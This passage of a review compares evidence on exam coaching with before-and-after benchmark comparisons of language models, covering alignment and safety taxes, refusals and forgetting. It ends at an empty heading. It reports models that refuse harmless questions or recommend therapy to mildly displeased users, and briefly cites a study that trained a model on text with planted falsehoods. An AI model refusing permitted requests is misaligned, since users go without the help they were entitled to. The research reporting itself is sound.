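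Thirteen of Becker's 70 estimates came from studies with no control group, so Becker filled in the missing control-group gains with averages from other studies. Briggs points out that this could mean comparing an 18-year-old at a private preparatory school in 1959 with a 16-year-old at a public school in 1978. Briggs also used Becker's regression models to predict 24 newer estimates. The predictions were typically off by 14 to 29 points, about as large as most of the effects. The result on test-taking skills comes from the same kind of regression, so it should be treated with caution too.

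Randomised studies can still overstate the effect of coaching if the two groups take the final test under different conditions. In some of them, coached students sat an official SAT while the control group sat a retired version that didn't count. The control group's scores often fell, probably because the students made less effort, and this made coaching look more effective. Randomised studies also don't always find smaller effects than other studies. In the meta-analysis by Hao and colleagues, which excluded studies without comparable control groups, the average effect was 0.36 in randomised studies and 0.15 in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

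Surveys broadly agree with the smaller SAT estimates. Two analyses of a national longitudinal survey, by Briggs and by Domingue and Briggs, found that private tutors and commercial courses raised maths scores by 13 to 15 points but had no significant effect on verbal scores. Briggs's best guess is that commercial coaching raises the combined maths and verbal score by about 30 points.

### Longer courses and diminishing returns

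Longer courses tend to produce larger gains, but not in proportion to their length. *Time and Method in Coaching for the SAT* (Messick and Jungeblut, 1980) found rank correlations of about 0.7 between contact hours and estimated effects. The relationship was logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the hours by a fixed factor. According to Allalouf and Ben Shakhar, the study estimated that the first 20 hours added about 20 points in maths and 12.5 in verbal, and that doubling those gains took 120 hours in total in maths and 250 in verbal. On the same curve, a 60-point gain in maths would require 720 hours, six times as many as a 40-point gain.

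Messick and Jungeblut concluded that average gains much above 20 to 30 points soon require almost as much time as full-time schooling. They suggested that contact hours might partly reflect course content, since longer courses may emphasise knowledge and skills more than practising test items. A plausible explanation for the diminishing returns is that students can learn the directions and a few strategies in an afternoon, after which further gains depend on learning mathematics or vocabulary. If so, gains from long courses should be more genuine than gains from short ones.

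Later studies weakened the evidence for an association between course length and coaching effects. When Briggs added newer studies, the rank correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.46 for verbal scores and from 0.71 to 0.48 for maths. Excluding studies without control groups lowered it further, to 0.31 for verbal and 0.41 for maths. Among the randomised studies in Becker's review, course length explained less than 1% of the variation in effects, compared with 37% among the non-randomised ones. Hao and colleagues found no significant relationship between hours of coaching and its effects.

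However, all but one of the randomised studies tested courses shorter than 30 hours, so they can't settle the matter. Almost everything known about long courses comes from studies in which students chose to take them.

### Whether coached scores still predict performance

A coached score is still useful to a university if students go on to do as well as it predicts. Researchers measure this predictive validity by correlating test scores with an outcome such as course grades. They have studied the predictive validity of coached scores much less than the score gains from coaching. The Carnegie Foundation's *Coaching and Test Validity* (2007) says that research on how often coached students earn grades that match their scores is "conspicuous by its absence", although a few studies exist.

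In some studies, preparation made scores more informative. Powers (1985), in *Effects of test preparation on the validity of a graduate admissions test*, examined the analytical section of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), taken by applicants to US graduate schools. Preparation meant getting used to the test through self-testing, and academic performance was measured by the average undergraduate grades that 5,107 candidates reported. After preparation, analytical scores seemed to relate more strongly to these grades and less strongly to verbal and quantitative scores. This is what we would expect if preparation removes difficulty unrelated to the skills being tested.

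Two older Israeli studies had similar results. Allalouf and Ben Shakhar describe a 1960 experiment by Ortar on 397 children who had never seen the test. After coaching, their scores correlated significantly better with teachers' judgements of their ability. In a 1976 study by Bashi, about an hour of coaching raised the scores of 4,559 Arab pupils on a test of abstract patterns by half to three quarters of a standard deviation. The scores also predicted school achievement slightly better after coaching.

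Allalouf and Ben Shakhar studied coaching among students who already knew the test format. They recruited 366 students preparing for university at eight institutes in Israel, all of whom had taken the national entrance test before. About three quarters, chosen at random, took a coaching course of roughly 40 hours, including homework, between two sittings of the test. Two of the course's 24 units taught general test-taking skills, and the others explained particular kinds of question. For verbal analogies, students learned about ten relations that might connect the two words, such as one thing containing the other.

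The coached students gained 24.5 points and the control group gained 0.7 on a scale with a standard deviation of 100, so the effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was larger in the quantitative section than in the verbal section. The two groups' gains did not differ significantly in English, which the course did not cover.

Allalouf and Ben Shakhar measured predictive validity by correlating test scores with students' average on Israel's school-leaving exams, which consist mainly of open-ended questions. In the coached group, the correlation was 0.41 before the course and 0.47 after it. In the control group, it rose from 0.55 to 0.60. The two increases were about the same size, and neither was statistically significant. Coached students' exam results were also not significantly lower than those of uncoached students with the same test score. Allalouf and Ben Shakhar concluded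 that coaching neither reduced predictive validity nor made the test unfair to uncoached students.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The researchers could obtain exam results for only 274 of the 366 students. They calculated that the study had a 57% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in the coached group's correlation.

The published averages and correlations also help check whether the gain was real. Students who scored ten points higher on the entrance test averaged about 0.6 points higher on the exams. If coaching raised entrance test scores by 24 points without teaching anything useful for those exams, coached students should have scored about 1.5 points lower on them than uncoached students with the same entrance test score. The group averages imply a shortfall of almost exactly that size, with a margin of error of about two points either way. The data therefore fit a gain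 wholly specific to the test at least as well as a wholly real one. The comparison is imperfect because students took some of the exams before the course, so what they learned on it could not have helped them in those exams.

Predictive validity is not very sensitive to score gains that don't reflect greater ability. Baydar (1990), in *Effects of Coaching on the Validity of the SAT*, simulated students who learned only test-specific tricks. With the share of coached students rising by one percentage point a year, coaching probably reduced the SAT's predictive validity by no more than 1% over ten years. A correlation depends on how students rank, and modest gains barely change the ranking even if they are entirely artificial. Stable predictive validity is therefore weak evidence about whether coached students learned anything.

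Comparing students' later performance with what their scores predicted is more informative, but the evidence is mixed. According to Allalouf and Ben Shakhar, Marron (1965) studied preparatory schools where scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Students from some of the programmes with the largest gains did worse at college than their scores predicted. Jones (1986) found no such shortfall among 2,127 medical students who said they had been coached, but did not report whether the coaching had raised their scores.

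### Score inflation and the second-test check

A more direct way to check whether pupils have learned a subject is to give them a different test of it. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district published its schools' results, so teachers had good reason to prepare pupils for its test. It used a commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", until 1986, then replaced it with a similar one, "Test B".

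Koretz and colleagues report third-grade scores in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for pupils in the seventh month of third grade. In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics on Test C. A year later, the median was 3.7 on the new test. By 1990 the median had risen back to 4.3. Taken alone, that rise looks like a solid improvement.

That year the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below its 1986 level. Under newer norms, which made the two tests more comparable, the score was 3.7, about six months below the result on Test B. Among the roughly 750 pupils who took both tests, the median in mathematics was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

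Lower effort on a test that didn't count is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers gave another sample of pupils a parallel form of Test B a few weeks after the official one, scores differed by no more than a month. Changes in the pupil population are also an unlikely explanation, since the schools' ethnic composition had hardly changed on average.

Because the two tests might have covered different material, the researchers wrote an alternative test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of question, some of them open-ended. They used scores from pupils in two other districts, where Test B was not high-stakes, to work out how scores on Test B and the alternative should correspond. Relative to that standard, pupils in the original district scored seven months lower in mathematics on the alternative test and three months lower in reading.

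The evidence for reading was less consistent. The median pupil had the same grade equivalent on Tests B and C, but a lower percentile on Test C (38th, compared with 42nd on Test B). In vocabulary, the median pupil scored two months lower on Test C.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of the claim that high-stakes tests inflate scores, objects that the evidence is thin and rests partly on this one study, which names neither the district nor the tests. That makes the result hard to check, but districts feared the political consequences of taking part, and one withdrew weeks before testing despite the promise of confidentiality. A fairer objection is that the results were preliminary and covered one grade in one district. They make a strong case that mathematics scores there were inflated, but they can't show how common or how large inflation is elsewhere.

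Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) gave a similar account of their own schools. They credited the initial gains on a new state test much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. Teachers' opinions are weaker evidence than results on a second test, but these teachers had little incentive to play down their pupils' learning.

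Coaching can inflate scores even when it teaches real knowledge. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) gives the example of an employer who tests applicants' vocabulary with 40 words. If someone teaches applicants those words before the test, they will know them, but their scores will no longer represent the rest of their vocabulary. Teachers do something similar, often reasonably, when they spend more time on topics that appear on the test and less on equally important ones that don't. Koretz calls this reallocation. Teaching pupils to eliminate wrong options, by contrast, can make them seem to know even the tested material better than they do.

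The district's results suggest that most of its score inflation in mathematics came from pupils learning the particular content of Test B. Test C was also multiple-choice, so general skill at eliminating options should have helped pupils there too, yet they scored seven months lower on it than on Test B. The shortfall was the same on the alternative test, which included open-ended questions. It should have been greater there if skill with options had caused much of the inflation. The comparison is only approximate because different pupils took Test C and the alternative test.

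Four of the coaching studies in the meta-analysis by Hao and colleagues measured transfer by giving students a different test in a similar area. One tested whether a course for the IELTS English exam improved results on the Oxford placement test. The average effect across the four studies was 0.06 and not statistically significant. This suggests that much of the usual gain is specific to the coached test, but with so few studies, the true effect on other tests could be 0.2 or more.

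### What carries over to language models

Because a model can be copied, studies of models can avoid several problems that distort studies of students. A developer can train one copy of a base model and leave another unchanged. The copies start out identical, so there is no self-selection, and nothing else happens to either between the tests. Students may try harder on a test that counts than on one that doesn't, but this difference in effort need not arise with the copies. A tester can also give both copies the same questions in many formats, whereas students get tired and remember what they have seen.

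Even a perfect control group shows only the effect of the training as a whole. A developer can separate the effects of its parts by training more copies of the base model, leaving out a different part each time. To do the same, researchers who study coaching would need a new group of students for every version of the course.

Effect sizes from human studies do not transfer to models. The figure of 0.26 is relative to the spread in students' scores, so it doesn't convert into percentage points on a benchmark for one model. The curve for contact hours is also a poor guide, because it describes courses lasting days or weeks, while a model's training covers far more text than a student could read in a lifetime. That leaves much more room both for real learning and for picking up regularities in how people write test questions.

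The closest human equivalent of contamination is practice on the identical form, which raised scores by 0.42 instead of 0.23. Students in those studies saw the questions only in practice sittings, but a model may have trained on the same question and its answer many times, so the model's advantage could be much larger.

Checking score gains against a second test is more useful for evaluating models than any of the human results, and it takes less effort. The second test should use new questions to detect memorised answers, and some of them should have no answer options, to detect gains that came from exploiting the options.

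## Developers' before-and-after comparisons: alignment taxes and bonuses

Most claims about alignment taxes and bonuses come from developers running a benchmark on a model before and after alignment training and comparing the scores. They have used the results to support two different claims. One is that alignment training doesn't reduce capability, which requires only that scores don't fall on tests that would reveal a loss. The other is that it lets the model do something it couldn't do before. A higher score is consistent with new capability, but also with better format compliance or with option exploitation.

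### Early taxes and bonuses

An early alignment bonus came from a prompt, without any alignment training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) preceded each test question with 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of writing short Python functions, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), did noticeably better.

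The prompt left the models' weights unchanged, so the bonus almost certainly came from bringing out an ability the models already had (elicitation). On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt imposed a small tax at every model size. Reformatting the Lambada questions changed scores much more than the prompt did.

OpenAI soon reported an alignment tax from actual training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by instruction tuning followed by RLHF. Scores fell on HellaSwag, on French-to-English translation, and on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Of these, only HellaSwag is multiple-choice. The largest model's zero-shot score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after instruction tuning and to 13.1 after RLHF, so most of the loss came before any training on human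 preferences.

Some of that loss may come from how answers are scored rather than from weaker reading. DROP uses F1, which measures word overlap with a short reference answer and so penalises correct answers written as full sentences. If the reference is "Chicago Bears", the reply "Chicago Bears won that game" scores 0.57 out of 1. A model that learned to reply in sentences would therefore score lower even if it read just as well.

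Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the losses by mixing ordinary next-token prediction into RLHF, but the largest model recovered only about two points on zero-shot DROP. In the same study, people preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. The examples in the prompt thus gave GPT-3 some of the benefit that InstructGPT got from training.

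### Anthropic's comparison of small and large models

The best-known claim of a bonus comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At Anthropic, they trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate how the largest one behaved when given an assistant prompt, then applied RLHF. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell for the small models, while for the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models it rose zero-shot and stayed level few-shot. Bai and colleagues gave an "almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models.

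Their appendix plots each benchmark separately and gives sample items, which differ a good deal in what they require.

| Benchmark | Does the prompt list the options? | What the tester scores | Effect of RLHF on large models, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Yes | Letter and answer text | Gain |
| ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science) | Yes | Letter and answer text | Gain |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | Yes | Letter | Gain |
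| HellaSwag | No | Text of each possible ending | Gain |
| Lambada | No options exist | Missing word | Gain |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | No options exist | Free answer | No gain |

A gain that disappears when both models are given worked examples suggests format compliance rather than new knowledge, better reasoning or option exploitation. However, a list of solved exam questions is very different from the conversations used in RLHF, so it may have lowered the tuned models' scores and hidden a real gain.

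The TriviaQA result also counts against added knowledge. TriviaQA is the only one of the seven benchmarks that tests factual recall without answer options, so new factual knowledge should have been easiest to see there. The result doesn't distinguish between format compliance and option exploitation. TriviaQA is also a single benchmark with its own subject matter, and RLHF might have caused the models to forget some obscure facts, which could have offset any gain.

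Bai and colleagues observed that listing the options tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. RLHF had a similar effect, which suggests that some of its apparent dependence on size came from the test format. But the lists were the same before and after RLHF, so they can't by themselves explain a change in scores. RLHF would also have had to change how well the models used the lists, for example by making large models better at choosing from them. The small models may instead have lost accuracy because the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which Bai and colleagues suggest may have made the training more suitable for large models.

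The gains on HellaSwag and Lambada need a different explanation, because neither prompt lists any options. On HellaSwag, which uses cloze scoring here, RLHF may have helped by making models favour better text. Bai and colleagues found something similar with answers from the programming question site Stack Overflow. After RLHF, the models' probabilities separated popular from unpopular answers more clearly, even though the models had become worse at predicting the text. Such an improvement could raise multiple-choice scores without improving what a model can write. On Lambada, a plausible explanation is that the models handle the format differently, since formatting mattered so much in the earlier experiments by Askell and colleagues.

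The coding results are the clearest evidence of elicitation. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models already trained on Python, using conversations that contained hardly any code. The large models still improved on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with no answer options to exploit. The largest model improved whether it had one attempt at each problem or 100, even when the researchers used the best sampling settings for each version. RLHF therefore probably did more than make the model produce its usual answer more consistently, since that would help little over 100 attempts.

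However, the code model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF version when its prompt contained a few sample conversations, including a couple of coding examples. The model therefore already had at least as much programming ability before RLHF as it showed afterward. RLHF also gave no advantage when the prompt included buggy code.

Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or focuses it on some of its existing behaviours, a question they called subtle and "perhaps ill-defined". For much of the training, the reward increased roughly in proportion to √D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. To make the question more precise, they suggested that training might count as focusing while this relationship holds and as teaching beyond that point. This is only a conjecture,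 because a straight-line relationship between reward and √D does not show that the model already had a skill.

These results support the claim that RLHF did not lower large models' overall performance on the benchmarks tested. Elicitation explains the results better than new capability does, although the gain on HellaSwag might reflect a real improvement in judging text.

### Base and tuned GPT-4 on the same exams

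OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Both models' prompts included solved questions with explanations, and both models generated an explanation before choosing a letter. The small difference is consistent with Anthropic's few-shot scores, which also stayed level after tuning.

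The average combines large changes in both directions. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, by 5.5 points on average. In Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which US high-school students take for college credit, chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7% and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. These changes may be mostly noise, since the fall in microeconomics amounts to four of 30 questions. If the exams were a random sample, the margin of error on the average change would be about 2.6 points either way. The data therefore rule out a large average loss but are compatible with a loss of two points or a gain of nearly three.

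OpenAI thought it was hard to compare the two versions fairly on free-response questions, because its testing method probably favours a model that follows instructions. Those questions would have helped to separate knowledge from exploitation of the answer options.

RLHF produced a large gain on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model avoids common misconceptions. One item asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. A base model may choose the familiar saying because it is common in text, even if it has learned a lot about training old dogs. Askell and colleagues found that putting TruthfulQA examples in the prompt raised scores much more than their assistant prompt did, so a large gain on this test doesn't require new knowledge. OpenAI didn't check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

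Comparing average accuracy before and after post-training doesn't show changes in a model's other properties, such as calibration. The base GPT-4 was well calibrated on a subset of MMLU, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Calibration was much worse after post-training. If training raises the probability of a model's preferred letter from 60% to 90% on every question, the model chooses the same letters and gets the same score, but its confidence becomes misleading.

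Preference training doesn't always worsen calibration. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B with a version further trained with reinforcement learning. When the models answered directly, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, and calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.17. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% when the models wrote out their reasoning but fell from 12.2% to 11.0% when they answered directly. A developer could have reported a large bonus or a small tax on the same problems, depending on the prompt. The scores don't show whether the bonus came from better reasoning or more complete working.

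### Measuring the tax as training proceeds

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked scores during training. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and then repeatedly trained it on the responses of its own that a reward model rated highest. They measured the alignment tax relative to the instruction-tuned model, so their figures exclude any loss during instruction tuning, the stage that caused most of InstructGPT's loss on DROP.

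As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation kept falling. Accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Early in the training run, a developer could therefore have reported a bonus on the multiple-choice tests and a tax on the others. The reading and translation tests compare generated text with reference answers, so a change in the model's style may explain part of the decline.

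Lin and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the tax, including stopping early and penalising large changes to the weights. The most effective of the existing methods was to average the model's weights before and after RLHF:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

An α of 0 gives the old model and an α of 1 gives the new one. For a given reward, intermediate values generally preserved benchmark scores better than the other methods did. Adding pretraining text during RLHF did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues improved the trade-off further by using different values of α for different layers, and extended the work to the larger Mistral-7B.

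The success of averaging shows that the size of the alignment tax depends on the method, so one training run can't establish how much ability a model must lose to be aligned. It doesn't prove that the tuned model still had the abilities it seemed to have lost, because averaging mixes some of the old weights back in.

### Safety training in reasoning models

The results so far come from older models that mostly answered without long reasoning. Since 2025, researchers have concentrated on reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, and on the "safety tax" from training them to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, on two sets of 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. The responses in one set, DirectRefusal, contained a short, fixed piece of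 reasoning and a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning.

The table shows percentage accuracy on two mathematics tests and on GPQA, the only multiple-choice test of the three, and the percentage of harmful requests that received harmful answers.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 16.7 |
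| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 91.6 | 58.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 87.4 | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 0.8 |

Average accuracy fell by 7.1 points with SafeChain and 30.9 with DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal loss is far too large to be noise, and it was greater on the mathematics tests than on GPQA, so trouble with answer letters can't be the main cause. But the model may have lost the habit of reasoning at length rather than the ability to solve the problems. The DirectRefusal data repeated the same brief reasoning 1,000 times, and the model was trained on it for five passes. It then scored lower on all three tests than it had before its reasoning training. A tester could check this explanation by making the model reason for longer, or by training another copy on harmless requests with equally brief reasoning.

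The loss with SafeChain is less certain. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point drop is three problems. Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, had reported that it could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues did not find this. A distilled DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA after SafeChain training, possibly because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain responses. Training on text that resembles a model's own output may disturb the model less. However, its safety also improved less, as its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

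Short reasoning in safety data may not always harm a model's reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. DirectRefusal's reasoning was both short and identical in every example, so the comparison with SafeChain can't show whether the shortness or the repetition caused the harm. The 2026 paper also describes other remedies, such as freezing the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training.

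*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as safety training that "will inevitably" sacrifice general performance. This definition assumes that the loss always occurs, which is an empirical question. The results from Anthropic's large models are a counterexample if RLHF for harmlessness counts as safety training. The survey adds that existing remedies reduce the loss but still leave a slight one.

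*SAVeR²* (2026) gives a more neutral formula. If J₀ is a model's reasoning score before safety training and J₁ its score afterwards, then

safety tax = max(0, J₀ − J₁)

The paper attributes this whole difference to safety training, and proposes a method that uses automatic checks to reward safe behaviour while trying to preserve reasoning. The attribution is reasonable if nothing else changes between the tests. But the formula records every bonus as zero, and it doesn't distinguish a model that can no longer solve a problem from one that refuses it or gives the right answer in an unexpected form.

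### Refusals and off-format replies

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions. Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to their data, which came from crowd workers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses. The models therefore learned what to avoid but not how to respond well, and a reply such as "I can't answer that" could easily earn a high harmlessness score. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on more requests for help.

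A benchmark question about viruses or computer security could trigger the same behaviour. Suppose a model would answer 75% of questions correctly but refuses 4% of them at random. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 72%, an apparent tax of three points with no loss of knowledge. Excluding the refused questions gives the right figure here, but would overstate the model's knowledge if it refused mainly questions it would have got wrong. A tester who knows only the score and the refusal rate can conclude only that the model would have scored between 72% and 76% if it had answered everything. Letter scoring does not register refusals, so the same model might show no tax.

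Testers therefore need to report refusals separately. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B, an older model, with four preference methods. They measured how often each version refused harmless requests, and separately judged the accuracy and completeness of its responses. Their judge model agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety judgements but only 77.6% of factual ones, which suggests that testers can count refusals more reliably than factual errors.

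When a model refuses a harmless question, the user still goes without an answer. A measure of usefulness should count that refusal, but it isn't evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

Likelihood scoring has a similar problem because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer responses, and all the answers that a rigid test allows may become very unlikely. Bai and colleagues saw this when they tested for gender bias with sentence openings such as "The CEO was a". After RLHF, the models were more than ten times less likely to continue with a gendered word. Any measured difference between such words was therefore likely to be mostly noise, so the researchers reworded the test. The same effect could lower accuracy in cloze scoring of a knowledge benchmark, even if the model would write the correct answer when asked normally.

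### The argument for a negative alignment tax

An alignment tax, in the broad sense, is what a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Some alignment researchers argue that this tax can be negative, because some techniques make a system more capable by making it better aligned. Companies competing to build stronger systems would then adopt those techniques out of self-interest.

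Their main example is RLHF, which makes a model's output less harmful. Leading companies adopted it largely because it also made their models more useful. The researchers cite Anthropic's results and the difference in usefulness between GPT-4 and its base model. They don't claim that RLHF solves alignment, or that a negative tax would remove every conflict between safety and performance.

Critics reply that usefulness and alignment overlap in this example, since teaching a model to follow instructions improves both. On this view, there would be evidence of a real tax if a base model usually ignored instructions but outperformed the tuned model when given the right prompt. The coding results of Bai and colleagues fit that description slightly, since the prompted code model did better than the one with RLHF.

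Another objection is that RLHF trains a model both to answer requests, which makes it more useful and perhaps more dangerous, and to refuse dangerous ones, which makes it safer and perhaps slightly less useful. A comparison with the base model measures only the combined effect. The right control would be a copy trained to be helpful but not harmless, which critics expect to be at least as capable as the fully aligned model. If it is more capable, safety training imposes a tax even when RLHF as a whole produces a bonus.

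Critics also mention opportunity cost. If a company could have gained more capability by spending the same money on something else, alignment was costly even though scores rose. A gain in usefulness also doesn't show that a very powerful safe system is as easy to build as a dangerous one. Defenders of the negative tax consider the dispute partly a matter of definition, and say the priority should be to find techniques that improve safety and capability together.

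The objection about combined training matters most for the benchmark evidence. Comparing InstructGPT and GPT-4 with their base models can't separate the effect of learning to help from the effect of learning to refuse. Huang and colleagues came closer to separating them by comparing the same reasoning model before and after safety training alone, and they found a loss of capability. That loss depended heavily on the training data, so it doesn't show that safety training must always reduce capability.

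Even with the right control, average scores could not show whether alignment training adds capability. Four of the seven benchmarks in Anthropic's average are multiple-choice. If training only made a model better at handling that format and raised its score on those four by five points each, the average would rise by 2.9 points without any new knowledge or reasoning. An unchanged average is also ambiguous, because a model may learn to answer some questions and forget how to answer others. And as in uncontrolled coaching studies, subtracting the earlier score from the later one counts the effects of anything else that changed between the two tests, including the prompt and the method of reading answers, as effects of training.

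## Question-by-question comparisons corrected for guessing

Similar average scores can hide large differences on individual questions. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), for example, compares two copies of a model on MMLU, one trained further on truthful text and the other on text with planted falsehoods. Their scores differed by 0.31 percentage points, or 44 questions. But the first copy correctly answered 768 questions that the second missed, and the second correctly answered 724 that the first missed, so their results differed on about a tenth of the test.

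*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) looks for such hidden changes by comparing a model's answer to each question before and after a stage of training. It covers nearly 30 before-and-after pairs of models and about 100 sub-benchmarks.

### Subtracting lucky guesses

Harmon and colleagues define forgetting (F) as the share of questions whose answers change from right to wrong, and backward transfer (BT) as the share whose answers change from wrong to right. The change in score is BT − F.

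On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. There should then be one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones. If a_pre is the accuracy before training, the share of lucky answers before training is (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1). A lucky answer looks forgotten if the model gets the question wrong afterwards. Harmon and colleagues set the probability of that at the overall error rate after training, 1 − a_post, so

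chance forgetting = ((1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)) × (1 − a_post)

A chance gain requires a wrong answer before training and a lucky guess after it, which gives the same product. The correction subtracts this value from both F and BT and replaces any negative result with zero.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test rises from 70% to 72%, with F = 8% and BT = 10%. Lucky answers before training make up 0.30/3 = 10% of the test. Multiplying that by the 28% error rate after training gives a chance value of 2.8%. Subtracting the chance value from F and BT leaves 5.2% forgotten and 7.2% gained by this method.

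The paper's illustration doesn't match its formulas. In the illustration, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, raw forgetting is 10%, and corrected forgetting is about 6%. The formulas give a chance value of (0.20/3) × 0.30 = 2%, so corrected forgetting should be 8%.

A model can't forget more than it knew, so under the same assumptions, forgetting can't exceed the starting score corrected for guessing, which is 60% in the example. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) applies this correction to average scores from 30 fine-tuning runs and finds no run outside the base model's margin of error. This is evidence against a large net loss, but losses offset by equal gains would not show up in the averages.

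### Gains and losses by training type and subject

The table shows results for five models derived from Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the percentage of questions lost, then the percentage gained, after any correction for guessing.

| Training | Started from | Maths with options | Free-response maths | Logic | Culture | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Base | 7.8 / 3.4 | 10.0 / 4.7 | 8.4 / 5.3 | 8.8 / 5.6 | 3.8 / 12.4 | 6.4 / 5.1 |
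| Instruction tuning | Base | 4.5 / 15.9 | 3.9 / 18.6 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 6.7 / 8.2 |
| Reasoning training (QwQ) | Base | 1.5 / 22.5 | 1.1 / 54.8 | 2.8 / 11.8 | 15.7 / 2.9 | 13.2 / 9.0 | 5.4 / 10.3 |
| Reasoning training, little data (s1.1) | Tuned | 3.2 / 9.4 | 1.4 / 32.2 | 2.8 / 5.7 | 7.5 / 4.6 | 2.3 / 11.3 | 3.9 / 6.2 |
| Reasoning training, much data (OpenThinker2) | Tuned | 1.0 / 10.1 | 1.5 / 37.5 | 1.0 / 6.2 | 7.6 / 2.9 | 2.8 / 3.8 | 2.9 / 5.3 |

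Instruction tuning raised the overall score by only 1.5 points but changed the result on about 15% of questions. The gains were mainly in mathematics and logic, and the losses mainly in culture and knowledge. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern more strongly. After instruction tuning, it lost 25.3% of the culture questions and gained 3.9%, while in mathematics with options it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%.

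However, the subject labels are misleading. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and "Knowledge" includes counting objects and a reading comprehension test, so losses in these groups are poor evidence that a model forgot facts. In science and technology, a much broader group, the instruction-tuned Qwen model lost 4.4% and gained 9.5%.

Reasoning training on large data sets had mixed effects. Models trained on narrow material, such as code, tended to forget more than those trained on a mixture. One 7-billion-parameter code model lost 17.7% overall and gained 6.7%. Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning. But in a later study of models with up to 80 billion parameters, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found that instruction tuning changed models most, while preference training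 changed them less and sometimes recovered part of what they had lost.

Averaging the weights from before and after training did not reliably reduce forgetting here, though it was the remedy that worked best for Lin and colleagues. It helped slightly where training had changed the weights by about 2%, but did harm where the change was 20% or more. Some averaged models repeated words without giving an answer.

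### Whether the correction removes the right amount

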